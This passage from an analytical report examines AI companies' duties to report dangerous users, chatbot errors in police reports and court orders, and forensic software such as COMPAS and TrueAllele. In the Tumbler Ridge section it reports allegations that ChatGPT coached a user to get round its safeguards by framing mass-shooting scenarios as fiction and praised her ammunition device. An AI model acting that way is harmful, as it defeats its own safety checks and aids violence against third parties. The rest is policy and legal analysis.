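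Another lawsuit resembles *Tarasoff* more closely. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI failed to warn the people he named in his conversations. The company had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A court willing to recognise a duty to warn could do so more easily here than in the Tumbler Ridge case, because this suit involves named victims. OpenAI also denies such a duty in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

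The Tumbler Ridge cases could continue even if OpenAI won on the duty to warn, because the plaintiffs also object to what ChatGPT wrote. Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fiction, and that it called a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made "super cute" and suggested improvements. A company can be liable for making a danger worse even if it has no special relationship with the victims.

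OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested that she seek professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and that her use then fell by more than 90 percent. These figures help the company answer the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they are less helpful on the question of what the company knew, because each refusal was also a possible warning sign, although some may have had nothing to do with violence.

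The plaintiffs will also have to show that a report would probably have prevented the attack. A report in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act, but they would have had disturbing scenarios to start from and perhaps no plan. In Poddar's case the police received a much clearer warning and still let him go.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the quoted conversations sealed, except for details about making weapons and references to third parties. Her order did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn. In its request, OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts when some companies may disclose messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act already allows disclosure to the government in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious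 injury. If the Act does not cover chatbots, it would not stop companies from handing over other users' less urgent conversations either.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a particular victim, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals were mistaken. It gave no figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell how much the flexible criteria have increased reporting.

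In the first half of 2026, government agencies sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. The company made more referrals in three months than it received requests of these two kinds in six. A referral can alert the police to someone they have never heard of, whereas a request for data usually starts with a crime or a suspect.

OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The other was a cyberstalking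 case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

The Brazilian referral may have saved a child's life, but the public evidence does not establish that. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty. The farmer was released after 54 days, so his detention began on about 20 June, before the quarter that the 200 referrals cover. OpenAI's main example therefore appears not to be one of them.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because a violent sentence can look quite different if ChatGPT suggested the scenario, if the user was writing a story with it, or if the user rejected the idea a moment later. OpenAI recommends that reports of child abuse include enough of a conversation to show its meaning, and the same reasoning applies to threats.

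Mistaken referrals are harder to find than failures to report a user who later attacks someone. Investigators and journalists go through a killer's chatbot conversations after the attack, but a harmless user whom police visit and then leave alone may be too embarrassed to complain and may not know who made the report. So even if there is no well-known victim of a mistaken ChatGPT referral, that would be weak evidence that OpenAI makes few mistakes.

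Software that monitors pupils' messages gives some idea of what can go wrong. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that a school's monitoring software had flagged an offensive joke by a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother said she spent the night in a cell. In Lawrence, Kansas, officials judged nearly two thirds of about 1,200 flagged incidents to be of no concern. OpenAI's investigators should make fewer mistakes, since they see more of the conversation and refer only a small share of what the company's software flags. But several reviewers can still all take a joke for a threat if they see the same words and don't know the person.

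OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country. The most useful information would be what the police found when they followed up. The public would learn more about the system from those findings than from a total number of referrals. The findings would not give a reliable error rate, because a visit that turned up no weapon might have been unnecessary or might have persuaded somebody to abandon a plan.

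### Other companies and new laws

Other companies also reserve the right to contact the authorities. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect somebody's health or safety. Google has long told users that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Neither provision specifies how imminent the danger has to be or who makes the decision. OpenAI's April statement gives more detail on both.

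In a lawsuit against Google, Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. According to the complaint, as Lior describes it, Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it. If the allegation is right, more flags would have achieved little, because nobody acted on them.

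Canada's Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The bill's summary, published by the Parliament of Canada, refers to "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations". Showing a helpline number, bringing in a human reviewer or calling the police could each count as an intervention. Because the wording is general, regulators would have to settle many details, including how certain companies must be before involving the police.

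British Columbia's then attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Critics worry that it goes too far. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue, would give companies a strong incentive to be cautious. The Department of Justice Canada's official statement on the bill and constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

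*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the main requirements in US state and federal chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and the prevention of harm. Reporting to the police is not a separate group. AB 1988, a California proposal, comes close to a reporting duty but does not create one. It covers "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.

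Under AB 1988, a companion chatbot would have to respond to the first such statement with a warning and a crisis line number. After another within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the conversation, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The company could notify the authorities but would not have to, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April. The written reasons would be useful in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI and British Columbia disagree about how the company reached its decision.

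A US law that requires companies to monitor conversations could make prosecutions harder, because a company that searches for the government has to respect the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests by private railways under federal rules, including tests the rules encouraged but did not require. A defendant could argue that compulsory monitoring of chatbots is also a government search without a warrant. Congress avoided much of this problem by leaving scanning for child abuse material voluntary.

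A legislature could copy that approach for threats. But a company that has to report only what it knows may prefer to know less, and the Stored Communications Act does not require it to read its users' messages. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance when the danger is obvious, though a court could be sure the ignorance was deliberate only if the company had gone to great lengths to avoid knowing.

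### How low the threshold should be

One argument for reporting more users comes from a US Secret Service study of 67 school attacks prevented between 2006 and 2018, which found that nearly all the plotters had told others about their intentions. Friends and classmates often stopped these attacks by reporting what they knew. A lonely teenager may now confide in a chatbot and nobody else, leaving the company as the only possible source of a warning. But the study examined only real plots, so it doesn't show how many people say similar things without planning an attack.

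Giansante argues that companies should not set their own threshold for reporting users. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, but chatbot companies have no comparable duty in Canada. Giansante believes this favours inaction, because a company that reports too little faces no penalty. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could change that even without new legislation. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its referral criteria.

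The bank comparison also shows how many reports a legal duty can produce. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a fine for failing to report and rarely suffers for reporting an honest customer, so it reports when in doubt. Those reports go to a financial intelligence agency and usually stay in a database, whereas a report that somebody may be about to attack a school sends police to someone's home.

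A simplified example shows what a lower threshold involves. Suppose a company ranks its most worrying users by how dangerous they seem. Fifty of the top 200 are planning an attack, as are 20 of the next 2,000. If the company refers only the top group, a quarter of its referrals are correct. If it refers both groups, the police hear about 20 more attackers, but precision falls to

70 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 3 percent.

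Officers would also have to deal with 1,980 more people who were not planning anything. Preventing 20 attacks could easily justify that many polite visits. The visits would be much harder to justify if officers arrived as they did at Kenwood. Police who find nothing in 97 out of 100 visits may also stop treating referrals as urgent. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which the company does not control.

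The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also doubts that the duty would stay limited to chatbots, since technology companies also carry emails, text messages and stored documents. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Geist would start by making companies publish their standards and the number of reports they send to the police. This modest proposal would help whichever side is right, because governments cannot sensibly choose a threshold for reporting without knowing what the current one produces.

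People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could call the police. According to the committee analysis of AB 1988, many users value companion chatbots because they do not fear being judged. Evidence from therapy suggests the concern is serious. The economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn of danger were associated with about 5 percent more homicides, perhaps because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Chatbots may differ, since an angry user who stops typing does not necessarily lose professional care. But chatbots also direct people to crisis lines, and users who stop confiding in them will not see that advice.

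Existing law could push companies towards reporting too much. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), bank employees wrongly suspected that a customer's cheque was counterfeit and called the police, who detained her. California's highest court held that the state's privilege for communications with the police barred most of her claims against the bank. The legislature has since removed this protection for reports that the caller knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth, but it still generally covers honest mistakes. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, a company in California could face very large damages for failing to report a dangerous user but almost none for carelessly reporting a harmless one.

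Companies can respond to some users without calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent can check a bedroom or call a doctor without an armed officer, but many teenagers will not have linked accounts, and some parents are themselves in danger.

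Canadian officials and Altman have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police. The experts could see reports from several companies and ask the police what came of them, to learn which warnings tend to be right. They would need strict limits on what they could keep and share, because they would also hold the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong.

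## Chatbot output in police files and court orders

When a police employee or a judge's clerk asks a chatbot for help, nobody at the AI company checks the answer, although OpenAI's staff do read flagged conversations before they call the police about them. Colleagues who later read the answer may not know a chatbot wrote it. In 2025, false statements from chatbots appeared in a British police report and in the orders of two US federal judges. A third judge suspected that ChatGPT had made immigration agents' reports less accurate.

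### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police expected trouble. It had intelligence about calls for local people to "arm themselves", and violence had surrounded the Israeli club's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The force recommended keeping the visiting supporters out, and the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on sports events, agreed on 16 October.

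After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report. In it, the police said that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. West Ham, a London club, played Olympiacos of Greece that evening.

Police preparing for a foreign club's visit usually ask other forces that have dealt with its supporters. But the force consulted only the Dutch police, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from the then chief inspector of constabulary. Asking London's police about the West Ham match would have exposed the mistake, because there was no such match.

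Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told a committee of MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", and he denied that anyone had used AI to find it. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Someone else in the force then told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called the match "an AI hallucination", a false statement that a language model presents as fact. On 12 January Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence and apologise.

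The MPs accepted that Guildford had not misled them intentionally. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and nobody initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". They had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, which was plenty of time to find the person who had done the search.

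### How much the invented match explains

The group banned the fans eight days before it considered the report containing the invented match, so the match could not have caused the original decision. It could only have helped to keep the ban in place when the group reconsidered it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) nevertheless attributes the ban to Copilot's false information.

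The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. They concluded that an AI search had supplied part of a letter the police sent to the group on 10 October, before the ban.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and linked only one, the match, to Copilot. Another, which looks like an ordinary human mix-up, was the number of officers on duty in Amsterdam. The police put it at 5,000, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

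The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, one person went into a canal, and he was a Maccabi supporter. The force had already received and assessed official Dutch reports that confirmed this, so an officer could have used them to correct the error, whether it came from a chatbot or a person.

Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The seven errors other than the match all exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam or the Israeli fans' part in it. Random mistakes would probably not all be exaggerations, although a chatbot might produce such a pattern if asked leading questions.

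His other criticisms do not depend on the use of Copilot. Some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit. The force consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after it had recommended the ban, and the officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. He also accepted that the match was high-risk and found the police's spoken briefings before the ban largely accurate, so the group might have reached the same decision without the written errors.

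On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that Guildford "no longer has my confidence", according to AP's *UK government urges police official to quit*. He stepped down that month with a payment of £57,800, the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reported.

In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford for possible gross misconduct, and two more officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford and the senior officer are alleged, among other things, to have failed to ensure that the report was accurate, a duty they had whether or not any of it came from a chatbot. The watchdog had not decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

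### Two withdrawn court orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. According to Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion contained quotations that the defendants denied having made and others that did not appear in the cited cases, and it misstated the outcomes of some cases.

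In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. An early draft went onto the docket, the court's official record of the case, without the usual review and citation checks. Neals withdrew it. In August he issued a corrected opinion, again refusing to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

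Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in southern Mississippi, made a similar mistake on 20 July in an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. In a second letter, Grassley (2025) noted that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited written statements by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

Wingate replaced the order after the state's lawyers objected. He initially called the mistakes "clerical", declined to explain them and refused to restore the original to the public docket, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). In October Wingate (2025) told the Senate, through the federal courts' administrative office, that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order from public documents in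 the case. An early draft had gone onto the docket without the final review, as in New Jersey. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in core legal reasoning.

That description is generous, because a judge who blocks a law has to apply its wording to the evidence, and this order contained mistakes about both. A corrected order can reach the same result, as the New Jersey opinion did, but the losing side is entitled to reasons based on its own case.

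The two judges said in almost identical sentences that the drafts had skipped their usual review, and neither explained how an unreviewed draft had reached the docket. They may be right that this review would have caught the errors. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and his staff to attach a printed copy of each case cited. The printing rule is useful because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It would not have exposed the four missing witnesses, so clerks should also attach the cited evidence.

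Neals put his ban on AI research and drafting into writing. Other judges and law professors argued that courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The intern had already broken bans by both Neals and the law school. A ban also gives staff a reason to hide chatbot use, and a reviewer who doesn't know about it has less reason to be suspicious.

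### An agent asks ChatGPT for a narrative

In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents in Chicago for using ChatGPT to write reports on their use of force. Her criticism was two sentences in a footnote to a very long opinion. She had seen at least one body camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to compile a narrative. She had also found discrepancies between official accounts and the footage, and thought that the use of ChatGPT might explain them (Lauer, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, 2025).

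Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), US courts judge force by whether it was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, so the agent's report has to record what he saw and why he thought force was necessary. If he types that he pushed a protester who would not move back, a chatbot might add that the protester was shouting and had clenched fists, because such accounts often contain those details. Both details would help to justify the push, but the agent may have noticed neither. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that the agent's method amounted to "begging it to make up facts".

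Ellis did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error, and agents can write inaccurate reports without it. The Department of Homeland Security did not respond to Lauer's questions. The day before Ellis published her opinion, an appeals court suspended her order restricting the agents, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. The plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Chicago Headline Club et al v. Noem et al*.

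### Why the errors are hard to catch

A face match often comes with a similarity score, and the alert at Kenwood High School allegedly came with a confidence figure. Officials can misread these numbers, but they can also see from them that a machine has made an estimate. Chatbots usually give no such figure and write true and false sentences in the same confident style. The false sentences can also be nearly right. West Ham did play a European match on 9 November 2023, so a reader who vaguely remembered it might have found the police report more convincing.

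Absurd errors are less dangerous than plausible ones. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried out report-writing software, it produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. Anyone would correct that, but a report that named the wrong brother could easily go unnoticed.

A long document also gives errors more places to hide. Suppose a chatbot drafts a report with 40 factual statements, and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

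1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

If one of 40 statements is false, a supervisor who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. Checking all 40 would catch the error, but could take up much of the time the chatbot saved.

Once somebody pastes a chatbot's text into an official document, the reader sees a police letterhead or a judge's name and may assume that a person has checked the facts. The people who found the errors mostly had their own reasons to look. CorMedix's lawyers knew what their clients had said, though their letter did not mention AI. Mississippi's lawyers knew who was in the lawsuit. In Chicago, the agent's camera recorded him using ChatGPT. An ordinary arrest report rarely gets such careful readers. Most convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, so a defence lawyer may never compare the report with the footage.

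### Rules for AI-written reports

Police can also buy software made for writing reports. Axon, a large supplier of body cameras, sells a tool that drafts a report from a camera's audio. Lauer notes that such tools largely avoid images because the companies do not think the software handles them well enough. Drafting from a recording is much safer than drafting from a one-sentence description, because an officer or a defence lawyer can check the draft against the recording.

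The benefits are less certain. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Adams and colleagues found that Axon's tool did not reduce the time officers at a New Hampshire police department spent writing reports. That year, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police they would not accept reports written with AI. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

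Utah and California now require police to label reports written with AI and an officer to confirm that they are accurate. California also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Keeping the draft is more useful than a label because the defence can see what the software wrote and what the officer changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had found in 2025 that Axon's tool did not save its original drafts.

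An agency can check compliance fairly easily when officers use a tool it has bought, but it is much harder to detect an officer who asks a chatbot on his own phone and retypes the answer. The intern in New Jersey and the Copilot user in Birmingham both acted without authorisation, so rules alone do not prevent this. But staff who follow the rules rarely make the news, so these two cases don't show how common violations are.

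Disciplinary records don't settle whether police staff follow the rules on AI either. Dorset Police, a force in southern England, reported that it brought no disciplinary proceedings over AI misuse between January 2023 and May 2026. Its staff may have followed the rules, or the force may have missed violations.

US federal courts have weaker rules on disclosing AI use than California's police do. Interim guidance of 31 July 2025, issued after both faulty orders, recommends that staff verify everything AI produces and warns against letting it decide cases, but recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of it, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). An intern could therefore verify the text badly and still decide not to tell the judge that it came from AI. Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the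 Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

In June 2026 Alex Murray, who leads British police chiefs' national AI centre, said several forces had been told to stop using AI to draft court statements because it was unreliable. He said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of its misuse. A week later, it emerged that a Derbyshire officer was under criminal investigation over evidence allegedly generated by AI, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*. Prosecutors contacted defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected.

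By October the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). If a chatbot advises a detective to drop a case, the file may contain only the decision, without a false quotation or invented match that someone could detect.

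## Risk scores and forensic software in court

A lawyer can expose a chatbot's invented quotation by looking up the case it cites. Software made for courts and crime laboratories is harder to check if the company that sells it keeps how it works secret. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, Cybercheck's maker claims it can place suspects at crime scenes, and TrueAllele analyses DNA left by several people on one object. Defendants have challenged all three, with very different results.

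### A risk score at sentencing

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again, generally within two years, and gives a separate score for violent offences. An official fills in a 137-item questionnaire from criminal records and an interview. The items cover age, past arrests, drug use, work, schooling and whether the person's friends have been arrested, but not race. Equivant says that the general risk score uses only six inputs and that the rest help officials plan treatment. It keeps the weight of each input secret.

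COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and rank a person against a comparison group. A score of 8 means the person ranks above about 70 percent of that group, not that they have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of those COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, police arrested 61 percent again within two years. Of those rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20 percent were arrested for one.

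Prosecutors said Eric Loomis was the driver in a 2013 drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied any part in the shooting but admitted two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. His sentencing report contained a COMPAS chart that rated him a high risk on every scale. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison.

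Loomis argued on appeal that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took account of his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

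The court did limit how judges may use risk scores. A judge may use a score to help decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether somebody can live safely under supervision, and on what conditions. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who decides that somebody can't live safely under supervision has more or less decided to send them to prison.

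Any report that includes a COMPAS score must also warn the judge in writing that the formula is a trade secret, that the score describes groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual, and that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also say that researchers have questioned in some studies whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as too risky, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

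### Why critics think the warnings are weak

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings do not tell judges how serious the problems are. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for some defendants doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4, and may leave it at 8 or ignore the score.

The warning about minorities is especially hard to apply. ProPublica found that COMPAS gave higher-risk ratings to 45 percent of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who were not. Northpointe replied that its ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Both findings can be correct if the groups are rearrested at different rates.

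In an invented example, police will arrest 50 of 100 people in one group again, and 30 of 100 in another. A score catches 60 percent of the future arrests in each group, and 60 percent of its flags are correct in each. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 30 are arrested, so it wrongly flags

20 ÷ 50 = 40 percent

of those who stay out of trouble. In the second group it flags 30 people, of whom 18 are arrested, and it wrongly flags

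12 ÷ 70 ≈ 17 percent.

An adjusted score could wrongly flag 20 percent of the people in each group who are not later arrested and keep its precision at 60 percent, but it would then catch only 15 of the 50 future arrests in the first group and 21 of the 30 in the second. While the arrest rates differ, a score that makes some wrong flags can't have equal precision in both groups while also catching the same share of future arrests and wrongly flagging the same share of other people. The arrest rates may themselves reflect where police patrol. A legislature could decide which measure matters most at sentencing, but a one-line warning leaves that choice to each judge.

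Secrecy also looks unnecessary here. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted new arrests in the Broward data about as well as COMPAS. A court could publish such a formula, and a defendant could check the score by hand.

Critics may overstate how far judges defer to risk scores. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences in Virginia's courts, but that judges often departed from the scores, particularly to show leniency to young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so this leniency removed much of the benefit that the scores should have brought.

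### Cybercheck and the Ohio cases

Cybercheck's accuracy is far more doubtful. Adam Mosher, who founded the Canadian company that makes it, Global Intelligence, has said that the software searches publicly available data online, builds a "cyber profile" of a suspect from online accounts and email addresses, and works out where that person's devices have been. He put its accuracy above 90 percent. A Cybercheck report given to police might place a suspect's device in contact with a wireless network near a killing, but it did not include the data behind that conclusion. Lists of the phones that pass a wireless router are not normally public, so defence lawyers had good reason to ask where the data came from.

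In an Akron, Ohio, homicide case, Mosher refused to give the software to defence experts because it was proprietary, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The judge excluded the evidence. Defence lawyer Donald Malarcik helped file a motion in another case that accused Mosher of lying under oath about his experience as an expert. Malarcik said he was shocked that prosecutors still relied on Mosher. Mosher did not answer the reporter's questions about the filing, and a company executive declined to comment because legal proceedings were continuing.

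Malarcik's side had also compared two Cybercheck reports about one defendant. They were nearly identical, but one placed him at the scene on the day of a fatal shooting and the other placed him there later that month. It seems more likely that the date came from the request typed into the system than from any trace his phone had left, though he could have gone there twice. Prosecutors later withdrew the Cybercheck evidence in that case.

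In Colorado, the defence lawyer Eric Zale investigated the witness instead of the software. Mosher had told a Boulder County court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases about child sexual abuse material. WIRED reports that Zale hired private investigators to look into Mosher's background, and that prosecutors then dropped the charges and sealed the file. A defence lawyer with little money could make similar inquiries by telephone, but they show only whether the witness is credible, and an honest witness can still present software that doesn't work.

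New York's state police cited Cybercheck in a criminal complaint in 2023, when they charged Edward Holley with the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reports that an investigator and Mosher both knew that local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. If Cybercheck linked Holley to the murder through wireless devices, that would be remarkable, because very few phones could connect to Wi-Fi in 2003.

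The Ohio disputes ended without any independent test of whether Cybercheck works, and none has become public since. Mosher has said hundreds of police agencies used Cybercheck. Defendants who pleaded guilty after seeing one of its reports would have to learn on their own that lawyers elsewhere had challenged it.

### What TrueAllele calculates

TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, has much better scientific support. Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places in a person's DNA. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent, which appear as peaks on a graph. A sample from one person gives one or two peaks at each place. A sample from a gun that three people have handled may give five or six, some so faint that they could be noise, and some variants may not appear at all.

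An analyst often can't tell which peaks belong to the same person. TrueAllele tries a very large number of possible combinations of contributors and compares the peaks each would produce with the peaks in the sample. This method, called probabilistic genotyping, gives a probability for every pair of variants that a contributor might have. The software then compares that probability with how common the pair is in the population. If it gives a probability of 80 percent to the defendant's pair, and 5 percent of people have that pair, the result at that place is

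0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16.

The peaks there are 16 times as probable if the defendant contributed to the sample as they would be if an unrelated person did. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio. The software multiplies the ratios from all the places, so even modest ones soon produce an enormous number. Fifteen places with a ratio of 5 give

5¹⁵ ≈ 30 billion.

Small errors multiply too. If a faulty assumption raised each ratio from 4 to 5, the final figure would be 28 times too high. A jury would probably convict on either figure, but an error of that size matters when the evidence is weak and the final ratio is in the hundreds. Even a correct ratio does not show when or how the DNA reached the gun.

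Experts can disagree about the assumptions behind DNA analysis software. Before the 2016 murder trial of Oral Hillary in upstate New York, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on a DNA sample, while a rival program, STRmix, gave one that favoured the prosecution. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own work, and later acquitted Hillary.

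### The source code in *State v. Pickett*

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge over a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, New Jersey. Conventional methods could not interpret the DNA mixtures that police had collected, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, which linked him to the evidence. His lawyers asked for the program's source code. Cybergenetics offered to let their expert inspect it under supervision and take handwritten notes, with a $1 million penalty if any of the code leaked.

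The company's founder, Mark Perlin, argued that reading the code was pointless because a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all of its roughly 170,000 lines. He said the proper check was to test the program on samples with known contributors, as several published studies had done. But a reviewer can start with the parts that handle faint peaks or multiply the ratios, and tests on typical samples may miss a fault that appears only in unusual ones.

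In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the source code of its DNA program, TrueAllele, under a protective order that would stop the defence from sharing it. The court could draw on examples of hidden faults in other DNA programs. An expert who read the code of New York City's own program had found an undisclosed function that removed some data from the calculation, and a coding error in STRmix had affected results in about 60 Australian cases. The court also noted that people connected to Cybergenetics had written many of the studies supporting TrueAllele.

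Under the ruling, a defendant can get source code only if he justifies the request with expert evidence and specifies what he needs, and the judge must consider how to protect the company's property. Pickett met that standard because the court still had to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable enough for a jury to hear its results, and his experts had explained how the code could help.

### The legal tests

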